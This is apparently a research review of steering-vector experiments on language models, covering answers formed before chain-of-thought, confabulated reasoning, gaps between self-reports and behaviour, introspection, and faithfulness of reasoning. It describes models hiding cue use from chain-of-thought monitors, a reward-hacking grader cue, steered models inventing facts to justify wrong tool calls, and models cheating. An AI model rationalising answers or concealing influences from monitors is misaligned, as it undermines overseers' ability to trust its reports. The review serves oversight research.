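Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tested five instruction-tuned models, which learn to follow instructions but get no special training in long reasoning. Two were Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and three were Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models answered four kinds of yes/no question:

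- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a soldier using an iPhone at Iwo Jima
- whether a statement fits a description of, say, three books on a shelf (logical deduction)
- whether an action is socially appropriate
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible

Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers saved the residual stream activation at the final colon for 500 training questions per task. They grouped the activations by the answer the model went on to give, then subtracted the mean "no" activation from the mean "yes" activation to get the steering vector. They randomised which option letter meant "yes", so the vector couldn't simply represent A or B.

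They then scored 500 new questions by the cosine similarity between the activation and the vector. The AUC, the chance that a random "yes" question outscores a random "no" question, was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

The table also includes two outside tests on 50 correct answers per combination. In one, the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and in the other, they had GPT-5 edit it slightly to imply the opposite answer. The gain from reasoning is an average over the five models, and the other columns give the range across them.

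| Task | AUC before reasoning | Gain in accuracy from reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, reasoning made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social judgements | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |

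Cox and colleagues suggest that answers on logical deduction are hard to predict because the models work them out while they write. The figures support this only partly. Reasoning helps almost as much on sport, where the average AUC is 0.91, compared with 0.75 for logical deduction. Within logical deduction, the relationship is the opposite of what their explanation implies. Gemma 2 9B gains the most from reasoning (from 65.4% to 89.6%) and has the most predictable answers, while Gemma 2 2B gains nothing and has the least predictable ones. The smaller model is right only about 62% of the time with or without reasoning, so many of its answers may be close to guesses, which no activation would predict well.

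An answer can also be predictable without being settled before the reasoning begins. The anachronism answers were almost perfectly predictable, yet slightly editing the reasoning changed more than half of them in every model. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models given a finished chain of thought tend to copy the answer stated in it, but the versions GPT-5 edited never stated an answer, so copying can't explain the changes. Cox and colleagues describe the anachronism answers as formed early but open to revision.

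The vector might also predict the answer because it reflects something about the question. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, checks for this by comparing its probes with a classifier given only the text. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as the text-only classifier's 0.631. They reached 0.976 only at the end. Cox and colleagues report no such baseline, so part of their AUC for anachronisms may come simply from the sentence mentioning an iPhone.

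### Pushing towards the wrong answer

For the steering experiment, Cox and colleagues kept only questions the model had answered correctly. They pushed each yes-or-no answer towards its opposite by adding the vector at every token after the prompt, at the layer with the highest AUC. For comparison, they steered with a new random direction for each question, equal in length to the vector and at right angles to it.

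Steering flipped more than half of the answers, and it flipped more than the orthogonal directions did in every combination of model and task. But the orthogonal directions also flipped many answers, and their flip rate tended to level off at around 50% as the strength increased.

That is the rate to expect from a model that can no longer reason. Suppose a disturbance ruins a share q of the responses, and that the model guesses in those cases. On a balanced yes/no task, half of the guesses will differ from the original answer:

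flip rate = q / 2

A control flip rate of 30% would therefore mean that the disturbance had ruined 60% of the responses. Ruining all of them would raise the rate to only 50%. Guessing alone can't explain a higher rate, so the rates above 50% are evidence that the vector pushes towards a particular answer, but they don't show why. A vector that only made the word "yes" more likely when added and "no" more likely when subtracted could flip every answer in this experiment, and comparing it with a random orthogonal direction wouldn't reveal that this was the cause.

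The gap between the vector and the control was widest in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because the orthogonal directions had less effect there, not because the vector was unusually effective. Cox and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to larger models being more robust to arbitrary disturbances.

The pushes were also very large. The researchers didn't normalise the vector and used coefficients from 2 to 20, so even the weakest push moved an activation by twice the distance between the "yes" and "no" averages. At the higher strengths, responses often became too garbled to extract an answer from, and most of the experiments stopped early for that reason.

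### Confabulation, non-entailment and hallucination

Cox and colleagues next examined the reasoning in cases where steering had produced a wrong answer. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, checked whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises, which gave four possible labels.

One of the paper's examples is the sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw". Messi is a footballer and free throws belong to basketball, so the right answer is "implausible". The reasoning in the table is made up to show how each label would apply.

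| Label | Premises | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | True | Follows | Messi plays football and free throws belong to basketball, so it is implausible. |
| Confabulation | At least one false | Follows | Messi plays basketball and free throws belong to basketball, so it is plausible. |
| Non-entailment | True | Doesn't follow | Messi plays football and free throws belong to basketball, so it is plausible. |
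| Hallucination | At least one false | Doesn't follow | Messi plays tennis and free throws belong to basketball, so it is plausible. |

The models' responses can be quite persuasive. Qwen 2.5 1.5B originally said no when asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate. After steering, it equated telling on people with whistleblowing, called it commendable and said yes, which the judge labelled confabulation. Gemma 2 2B's response to a question about fruit prices was much stranger. It wrote that limes were the cheapest and then concluded that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible, which is a clear non-entailment.

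To check the judge's consistency, Cox and colleagues had it label 200 randomly chosen responses twice. The first time, it labelled 54% as hallucination, 23.5% as confabulation, 20% as non-entailment and 2.5% as sound. The second time, it labelled 61% as hallucination. The two labels matched for 81.5% of the responses, but the researchers report no comparison with human labels.

The paper's two main failure modes, confabulation and non-entailment, together made up less than half of the sample. This weakens one of its arguments. Cox and colleagues say that steering can't simply have broken the models' reasoning, because choosing a false premise that supports the new answer takes intact reasoning. That is reasonable for the quarter of responses that were confabulations. But broken reasoning would produce hallucinations, which combine a false premise with a conclusion that doesn't follow from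 it, and their share grew with steering strength.

Some of these labels were also bound to appear, because written reasoning for a wrong answer must contain a false premise, a faulty step or both. The useful evidence is therefore each label's share and the content of the false premises. Interpreting the shares would require the same labels for wrong answers that the models gave without steering, which the paper doesn't provide. In one steered response, a 1.5-billion-parameter model read "Mel finished above Ada" and inferred that Ada finished above Mel. It may have been rationalising, or it may have made the kind of mistake that small models make anyway.

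### Reasoning models

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The AUC was considerably lower than for the other models on every task except anachronisms, where it was above 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect compared with steering along the orthogonal directions, even on anachronisms. They hypothesize that a reasoning model's answer depends more on the text it writes and less on any early leaning.

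The steering method may be partly responsible. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, so only part of the network processes each token. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left the same model out of their steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different technique.

They did steer two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The decision in question was whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or to reply without one. Before the first word of reasoning, a linear probe could predict the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The researchers then steered with the difference of means from that position. At the highest strengths, this changed the following shares of decisions:

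| Model and benchmark | Pushed away from a tool call | Pushed towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector for true versus false statements, taken from an unrelated task, changed none of the decisions, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. GPT-OSS 20B's resistance isn't typical of all reasoning models, although GLM-Z1-9B also mostly kept its decisions on When2Call.

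In one case, a user said "play baby Shark" and the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards calling a tool, it noted the mismatch, suggested that the volume tool might be what the user wanted, and set the volume to 100.

Two judge models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the responses by how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on a label for 161 decisions that flipped towards a tool call. In 108 of these, the model had invented facts, default values or user wishes. In another 48, it had acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. Of 88 flips away from a tool call, only four involved invented support, and most of the rest involved extra hesitation or a visible change of mind. For example, when Qwen3-4B did not search for a hair salon in Pleasanton, its reasoning raised the concern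 that the user hadn't named the state.

The difference makes sense, because justifying the use of the wrong tool requires a factual claim, while a doubt is enough to justify not using the right one. An auditor who counts only false statements would miss much of the rationalising. The counts may be somewhat inflated, since the judges knew from their instructions which response was steered and in which direction.

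### What the vector represents

Cox and colleagues interpret their vector as representing the answer the model has already settled on. It could instead represent a bias towards "yes" or a property of the question.

A general bias towards "yes" is the easiest to test. The researchers converted each vector directly into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. Many of the highest-scoring words were meaningless fragments, but some were informative. On anachronisms, where "yes" means that the sentence couldn't be true, the "yes" direction favoured "impossible" in three of the five models. On the other tasks, words like "wrong", "unacceptable" and "incompatible" were on the "no" side. A general bias would not produce this pattern.

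Each task's vector may still push the model somewhat toward the answer phrase used in that task. Asking the model whether a sentence is implausible, instead of plausible, would test this.

It is harder to rule out that the vector encodes a property of the question, and Cox and colleagues partly accept this. They doubt that a model has a feature for "my answer is A", and think that the vector picks up general concepts, such as implausibility, that determine the answer in context. For a sentence about sport, plausibility depends mostly on whether the athlete and the action belong to the same sport. Strengthening that concept could make the model represent Messi as a basketball player. Its reasoning would then be false about Messi but would accurately describe how the steered model reached its answer, so it would not be post-hoc.

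An auditor could check this by asking the steered model, in a separate prompt, which sport Messi plays. If the response is basketball, the steering has probably changed what the model represents about Messi. If the response is football but the model's reasoning used basketball, the false premise looks much more like something generated to support the answer.

### Where the push takes effect

Cox and colleagues compute the vector from activations before the reasoning begins, but they add it at every later token, including those in the final answer. A changed answer therefore doesn't show that the answer was already determined before the reasoning began. Steering may have altered reasoning that would otherwise have determined the answer, or it may have affected only the answer word.

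Cox and colleagues use the non-entailment cases to argue against the first possibility, that steering works by changing the reasoning. If it did, they say, the reasoning should support the new answer, but in these cases the reasoning stays correct while the conclusion changes. This argument applies to those responses, about a fifth of the sample, but not to the confabulations. The researchers concede that steering the final answer word would also produce correct reasoning followed by a wrong conclusion. Yuan and Vlachos's vector for contradictions worked only at the final answer, which shows that this is a real possibility.

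Qwen3-4B can decide with or without writing out reasoning first, and its results suggest that the reasoning transmits some of the effect. At the highest strength on When2Call, pushing towards a tool call changed 62% of its decisions with reasoning but only 29% without. On BFCL the figures were 53% and 27%. The reasoning seems to have given the vector many more tokens at which to act, and each altered sentence became input for the next. If the push had only overridden the decision at the end, the reasoning should have made little difference.

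Cox and colleagues propose stopping the steering just before the final answer. This would remove any direct effect on the answer word, but the steering would still act throughout the reasoning. Steering only at the colon would be a stricter test of whether an early answer carries through to the end. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports that, at the end of each answer choice in the prompt, models from three families represent whether that choice is correct, and that steering with this direction makes them confabulate support for the chosen option. Those tokens would be another suitable place to steer, because the steering would end before the reasoning began.

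An auditor could also give the steered reasoning to the unsteered model and ask for an answer. If the unsteered model gives the wrong answer too, the text alone is enough to produce the effect. If it returns to the right answer, steering must have changed the answer through something other than the text.

### Explanations without steering

These experiments are good evidence that language models can write fluent support for an answer caused by something other than good reasons. The steered models gave reasons about whistleblowing or the user's wishes, but they would have answered differently without the steering. However, the share of confabulations among strongly steered wrong answers does not measure how often models do this in ordinary responses.

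Studies without steering suggest that this depends heavily on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their activations partway through reasoning, and had another model look for the answer in the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probes could predict the answer almost from the start, well before the other model could find it in the text. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probes for DeepSeek-R1 started close to chance and improved at about the same rate as the model reading the text. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probes' predictions also changed sharply, so they probably reflect real uncertainty.

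Boppana and colleagues also found that ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than chance in these long chains of thought, while probes that combined many tokens succeeded. A weak result from a single position, like most of those for GPT-OSS 20B, is therefore poor evidence that the model has no early answer.

Stopping a model early gives further evidence that written reasoning can contribute to a model's answer. In one test in *The Last Word Often Wins*, the model was right 14% of the time when it had to answer after two steps, 27% after three and 56% after the whole chain. However, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues report in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* that on analytical and commonsense questions, the chain of thought is often post-hoc in both instruction-tuned and reasoning models, justifying an answer the model had already reached. Models that had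 learned to reason by imitating a stronger model relied heavily on their chain of thought.

Reasoning that follows an early answer can still be valid, just as a student who recognises the answer to a sum can still write out a valid derivation. The harm comes when the early answer is wrong and the model justifies it anyway, and an auditor could look for these cases without steering. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got about a third of the anachronism questions wrong after reasoning, but its answers were almost perfectly predictable beforehand, so most of those mistakes were predictable too. The auditor could collect the false premises from the reasoning behind these mistakes and ask the model about each one separately. If the model wrote that a soldier at Iwo Jima could have owned an iPhone, but correctly states when asked that the iPhone came out in 2007, the premise was probably there to support the answer.

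## Steering what a model says about itself and what it does

An explanation of one answer is a narrow kind of self-description. Models will also describe their general tendencies, such as how much risk they take. Researchers would like to use these self-reports to predict behaviour, because a questionnaire is much cheaper than a full behavioural test. That works only if the self-report and the behaviour have a common source inside the model, and steering can test for one. Suppose a single internal quantity r determines both:

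self-report = a·r and behaviour = b·r

Anything that changes r must then change both in a fixed ratio, so a vector that changes only one of them can't be acting through r.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. Earlier researchers had found gaps between models' self-reports and their behavior, but a questionnaire and a task are different prompts and may put the model in different internal states. If both are given in one conversation, the model may act in line with its earlier answers. With steering, researchers can apply the same vector at the same strength in two separate conversations.

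### Nine vectors for risk-taking

The researchers measured behaviour with two tasks that psychologists use on people. In the Columbia Card Task, the model is given the odds and stakes for 32 face-down cards and outputs the number it would turn over. Each safe card earns points, but a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the model outputs the number of times it would pump a balloon. Each pump increases the reward but might burst the balloon.

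One of the two questionnaires, DOSPERT, asks how likely the respondent is to do each of 30 risky things. The other, the Big Five Inventory, covers general personality and never mentions risk. Kocielnik and colleagues combined its scores into a profile associated with risk-taking in people, which includes high extraversion and low conscientiousness. They calculated all results from the probabilities of the possible answers. For the card task, the score is the log odds of turning over more than half the cards.

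They built vectors in nine ways, from four kinds of contrast, for four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured a vector's effect as the score with the vector added minus the score with it subtracted. They divided this difference by its standard deviation across random directions, and counted an effect as beating the control if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations in the intended direction. The table gives median effects in the same units.

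| Source of the contrast | Example of the two sides | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | "Take maximum risks" / "Be extremely cautious" | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| The model's own choices | Rounds where it would turn over many cards / few cards | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | Someone who seeks thrills / someone who avoids them | 0.7 | 6.6 |
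| Personality profiles | Outgoing, careless and calm / reserved, organised and anxious | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Five of the nine methods built vectors from descriptions of people's risk-taking or general personality. Across the four models, these vectors beat the control in 31 of 40 self-report comparisons but in none of the 40 behavioural ones. Vectors from the model's own choices beat the control in all 16 behavioural comparisons, but their typical effect on self-reports stayed within the range of the random directions. Only vectors from the task instructions seemed to affect both self-reports and behaviour, beating the control in 24 of 32 self-report comparisons and 11 of 16 behavioural ones.

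Weak steering doesn't explain why descriptions affected self-reports far more than behaviour. The descriptions' average effect on behaviour never exceeded 1.3 units at coefficients from 0.5 to 8. Kocielnik and colleagues also put the same descriptions in the prompt, which typically moved the models 11 times as much as steering with a coefficient of 1, but self-reports still changed far more than behaviour.

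### Removing the wording cues

One task instruction includes the phrase "flip as many cards as possible". A steering vector built from it may therefore encode a preference for large numbers, which would raise the card score regardless of the model's attitude to risk.

To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve "shortcut" directions from contrasts such as "Always turn over many cards" against "few cards", or answering 5 against answering 1 on a questionnaire item. They then subtracted the part of each steering vector that lay along these directions. The task-instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for the own-choice vectors, and what remained of them did not beat the control at any strength. The "many cards" direction alone moved the card score more (2.9 in log odds) than the vector from the instruction to take maximum risks (1.9). So the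 task-instruction vectors, the only kind that appeared to move both self-reports and behaviour, did so largely through the wording of the instructions.

The removal may go too far, though, because turning over more cards in the card game is itself taking more risk. Kocielnik and colleagues accept that the cues may express part of the intended policy. A task in which the riskier choice is the smaller number would separate taking risks from choosing larger numbers.

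The own-choice vectors have a possible confound that none of the twelve shortcut directions covers. A model that turns over many cards in some rounds and few in others may be responding to the odds. The vector could then represent "this round is safe". Adding it would make the model turn over more cards without making it more willing to take risks, so there would be no reason for its questionnaire answers to change. This would also explain why the vectors transferred so poorly to the other task, where they had only 7% of the effect of vectors built for it. An auditor could check this by building the vector from rounds with identical odds and stakes, using different personas in the prompt to get different choices.

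Part of the effect on self-reports also comes from shortcuts. Removing the shortcuts left the vectors that moved self-reports with about 65% of their effect. Directions for choosing large quantities shifted the Big Five score by 0.11 to 0.29, not far below the 0.15 to 0.44 of the steering vectors. They did so even though many of the questionnaire items are reverse-scored to cancel out a general tendency to agree.

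### Pushing words and actions apart

The vectors that move behaviour and those that move self-reports are nearly at right angles. Removing from each kind whatever it shares with the other left 92% to 102% of its effect. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore tried combining them:

v = (1 − β)·B ± β·S

The researchers combined two unit vectors, B from the model's own choices and S from descriptions of people, using β, between 0.3 and 0.7, to set the balance. They rescaled the combined vector before adding it to the activations. With a plus sign between the two terms, behaviour and self-report moved in the same direction 91% of the time. With a minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

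If B and S were the same direction u, the combination with the minus sign would reduce to (1 − 2β)·u. Behaviour and self-report would still move together, and both would reverse once β passed 0.5. The results don't fit that prediction, so a single shared direction can't account for both kinds of vector.

These percentages reflect only the direction in which each score moved. Two unrelated changes would have opposite signs about half the time, so 69% is less impressive than it sounds. A model whose scores moved in opposite directions also did not necessarily describe itself as cautious while turning over most of the cards. The figures exclude combinations of model and questionnaire in which S failed to push the self-report towards risk, and including them lowers the overall rate from 77% to 70.5%. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.7 made the divergence more reliable, increasing its rate from 66% to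 87%, but reduced the effect on card choices from 42.4 to 8.8 units.

Even so, someone with access to a model's activations could push its choices towards risk and its self-reports towards caution. Kocielnik and colleagues found this about as easy as producing the opposite mismatch. If someone did this, an evaluator who relied on the questionnaire would be worse off than one who had no self-report.

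### Whether one process could still lie behind both

Separate directions may still feed the same later part of the network, which might weigh possible gains against possible losses both when the model fills in a questionnaire and when it plays the card game. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), an earlier study based on prompting, favours this kind of explanation, in which a shared upstream state produces both self-report and behaviour.

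Kocielnik and colleagues also removed directions from the model's activations at every layer and token, not just from the steering vector. When they removed the own-choice directions this way, the task-instruction vectors kept only 29% of their effect on self-reports. Something in the own-choice directions therefore seems to matter for self-reports too, though they decline to interpret this result.

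They are right to be cautious, because the shared process might have nothing to do with risk. When they removed the twelve shortcut directions from the activations, steering no longer moved self-reports in the intended direction, whereas removing twelve random directions left its effect intact. Removing the shortcut directions also shifted the models' unsteered answers. Both tasks and both questionnaires require a number as the answer, so the shared process may be the one that turns an internal signal into a number.

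A good test would be to steer with B and S separately, measure how each changes the activations at every layer, and look for a later component that responds to both. Researchers could then remove that component without steering. If it represents the model's attitude to risk, removing it should make the model's card choices and questionnaire answers vary less between personas, while leaving its answers to unrelated numerical questions the same. Copying the component's activation from a run with risky choices into a questionnaire run should also make the self-report riskier.

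Models trained on risky choices would be a good first test case. In *interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, researchers fine-tuned models on 288 multiple-choice questions to be either risk-seeking or risk-averse. When asked to rate their own attitude to risk from 1 to 10, the models gave ratings that fitted their training, although the training data contained no self-descriptions. Fine-tuning changed both self-report and behaviour, but it can alter many parts of a network, so only a test inside the model could show whether it strengthened one process behind both or changed two separate ones.

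### The contrastive set decides what an audit reaches

If an auditor builds a vector from descriptions of cautious people and adding it doesn't change the model's decisions, caution may still influence them. The vector may only affect how the model talks about caution. Conversely, if a vector built from decisions changes the decision but not the self-report, the reason may be that such vectors rarely affect self-reports. It is therefore safer to build vectors from both sources and report how each one affects the decision and the text.

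Vectors built from descriptions sometimes do change behaviour. Cyberey and colleagues built their gender vector from stereotyped sentences, and it changed loan decisions. Anthropic built its emotion vectors from short stories, and some of them changed how often Claude cheated. The risk-taking result is a warning that such vectors can fail to change behaviour, but it covers only one trait, four fairly small models and single decisions, so it doesn't establish a general rule.

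The gap between self-report and behaviour extends beyond risk. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* works out which costs best explain a model's decisions in four areas of medical diagnosis and compares them with the model's stated objectives. Many of the models, which included frontier ones, made fairly consistent decisions but had significant weaknesses in reporting their own preferences.

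### Being right and sounding sure

A model's stated confidence is a self-report that researchers can check against its accuracy, because answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time. Models are usually overconfident. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for two directions in the activations of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, one for how likely the model is to be right and one for its stated confidence.

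For the first, they had each model answer every question 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict the share of correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 at every layer.

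The relationship looked different when Miao and Ungar used differences of means, which again shows that the result depends heavily on the contrast. When the model only rated its confidence, the directions for stated confidence and for accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt also asked it to solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and attribute it to interference from problem-solving. The name is questionable, because the prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The request to solve the problem seems to have been enough to lower the similarity.

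Steering along the stated-confidence direction worked well. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% with a coefficient of −0.75 and 86% with a coefficient of 0.75. Vectors built from mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on general knowledge questions, though much less in Qwen than in the other two models.

Miao and Ungar only read the accuracy direction and did not steer along it, so their experiment doesn't show whether strengthening it would make the model right more often. The direction might only track how hard a question looks. They found that when a model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, steering its confidence more strongly made its answers less accurate. Two directions can therefore be nearly at right angles without having independent effects, which is another reason not to treat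 geometry alone as proof of separate processes.

They went on to use the probe to correct the self-report. For each question, they took the probe's estimate of accuracy and chose the steering coefficient that would make the model state roughly that number. The calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell as follows:

| Model | Without steering | With steering |
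|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

Miao and Ungar conclude that overconfidence is a failure to read out information that the model already has. Their results show that the activations contain this information, but not that the steered model has learned to use it. The researchers' probe set the estimate, and steering made the model output it. The user gets a better estimate, but an auditor shouldn't count it as evidence that the model can report on its own state.

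### Asking a model whether it notices

Lindsey (2025) tested that ability directly by adding a vector for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and asking the model whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, and they almost never reported an injection when there was none.

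*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* investigates how models detect concepts injected into their activations, mainly in Gemma3-27B. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. At a steering strength of 4, the model reported about 39% of the injections and never reported one that hadn't happened. At a strength of 2, it reported 10.8% of the injections and also named the concept correctly in 4.6%.

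Steering might make a model more likely to say "Yes" to anything. Godet found some support for this in another model, where steering pushed the answer towards "Yes" even on whether 1 + 1 = 3. But if a single direction towards "Yes" explained the model's reports of detecting a concept, a vector and its exact opposite couldn't both trigger them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested this by subtracting one concept's vector from another's and steering with the difference in both directions. Among pairs of concepts that the model often detected, both directions triggered a report in 23.3% of cases, so a bias towards "Yes" may contribute to the reports but can't fully explain them.

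The study traces the reports to two groups of features, the components into which the researchers broke down the network's computation. The process has three steps:

1. The injected vector activates "evidence carriers" in the layers just after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of these, each sensitive to a different direction.
2. The evidence carriers suppress a smaller group of "gates" in later layers. Without an injection, the gates are active and promote the answer "No".
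3. With the gates suppressed, the model can answer "Yes".

To test the gates, the researchers injected a concept but reset the top-ranked gates to their normal activity. The rate at which the model reported an injection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed activity into runs without an injection, the model falsely reported one up to 25.1% of the time. Naming the concept depended much less on the gates. When the researchers began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time when they also reset the gates.

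This ability seems to come from training after pretraining. The base version of Gemma, which has only learned to predict text, reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, whose developers publish the model after each stage of training, accurate detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Later training also seems to suppress the ability. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from Gemma at a steering strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding a trained vector at one layer raised detection on new concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms. Low detection rates in ordinary use therefore don't show that a model lacks the ability.

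### Why noticing is not the same as explaining

To explain an answer, a model would need to know which of its internal states affected that answer. The injection experiments test only whether the model can tell that an unusual state is present, and the model has made no earlier decision that the injected concept could have influenced. The evidence carriers respond to a vector unrelated to the conversation, whereas the influences that matter in an audit are usually related to it. In the bake sale question, the text mentions the men's wealth, so a mechanism for detecting disturbances might find nothing.

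A model's self-reports also depend on the prompt. Gemma detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms when the prompt didn't mention injections and only asked whether it noticed anything unusual. That prompt is closer to the situation of a model explaining an ordinary answer. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad asked three open models about emotion-like states while intervening on their activations. Misleading examples in the prompt shifted the reports towards the answers in those examples, so a report that is accurate with one prompt may not be with another.

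Naming the concept is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than detecting it, because adding a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model has examined its internal state. Similarly, if an auditor adds a wealth vector and the explanation then mentions wealth, the vector may have produced the word directly, without the model having any access to the reason for its answer.

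An auditor could reduce this problem by steering the model only while it answers, then turning the steering off before asking for an explanation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to test whether a Qwen model could detect steering. They steered only during the first turn of a conversation, so the model had to rely on its stored activations. It detected the steering 0.3% of the time by default and 39.9% of the time when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work.

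The auditor could then inject two concepts that the model detects equally often, one that changes its answer and one that doesn't, and ask the model which one affected the answer. If the model names both equally often, it is only reporting which concepts were present. The test gives evidence that the model has some information about why it answered as it did only if the model reliably picks the concept that changed the answer.

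## Steering models to acknowledge what influenced them

A model may have information about what influenced its answer but leave it out of its explanation. Some researchers therefore steer models to disclose more. They build a steering vector by contrasting explanations that mention a known influence with explanations that omit it, then add the vector to the model's activations while it writes.

The post *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* on the Alignment Forum, a forum for AI safety research, suggests that models may omit an influence because statements in a chain of thought generally serve a purpose, and reporting a cue often doesn't. If so, modest steering might be enough to make a model report the cue. Developers could instead train models to disclose more, but training that targets the chain of thought can teach a model to hide relevant information. Steering avoids that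 risk because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

### How researchers measure disclosure

The most detailed study so far is by Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They added one of four cues to multiple-choice questions, always pointing to a wrong option:

- a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C
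- a block of metadata that gives C as the answer, with a success rate of 89% and a note that it was peer reviewed
- a piece of grading code that accepts any response containing C
- a message telling the model that it has gained unauthorised access to the system, that the answer is C, and that it may decide whether to use this.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the cue. The researchers counted a response as cue use if its final answer was the cued option, and they report hidden cue use as a rate:

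hidden cue use = cued answers without a mention of the cue / all cued answers

The study therefore infers cue use from the model's answer, and this inference can be wrong in both directions. A model might pick the cued option by coincidence, or the cue might make that option more attractive without changing the answer. The first error seems fairly rare. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, the two Gemma models in the study were wrong about 85% of the time and chose the cued option about 68% of the time. That leaves 17% for the other two wrong options, or 8.5% each. If coincidental errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, the models also picked the cued option by coincidence about 8.5% of the time, which is one in eight of their cued answers. Nobody counted the second error, so the measure probably misses some influence.

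Asking each question both with and without the cue would show more directly whether the cue changed the answer. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) includes a condition without cues, along with hints that point to the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy without cues but kept every question in the test, whether or not the cue had changed the model's answer. Many of the acknowledgements they count therefore concern a cue that the model didn't follow.

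### The denominator behind a 46% recovery

Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) had already reported, in *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, that probes could detect faithfulness in reasoning models' activations and that steering could change it. They take this as evidence that the middle-to-late layers encode faithfulness, to some extent, as linear directions. Steering recovered "monitorability" in up to 46% of cases, with collateral effects below 5%. Vectors built from synthetic text worked about as well as those built from the model's own responses.

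Monitorability is a weaker property than faithfulness. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes it as whether an outside monitor can recover a specific property of the model's behaviour from the chain of thought. A chain of thought could reveal that a cue mattered and still describe the model's computation poorly.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that the 46% is also a share of only the responses that were unfaithful before steering. They report responses that changed from faithful to unfaithful separately, as collateral effects. Suppose 20 of 100 responses are unfaithful at first. Making 46% of them faithful gains about nine. If 5% of the other 80 become unfaithful, that loses four, so the net improvement is about five responses in 100.

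Nguyen and colleagues prefer to report the net change over all responses:

change in acknowledgement = (responses that gained a mention − responses that lost one) / all responses

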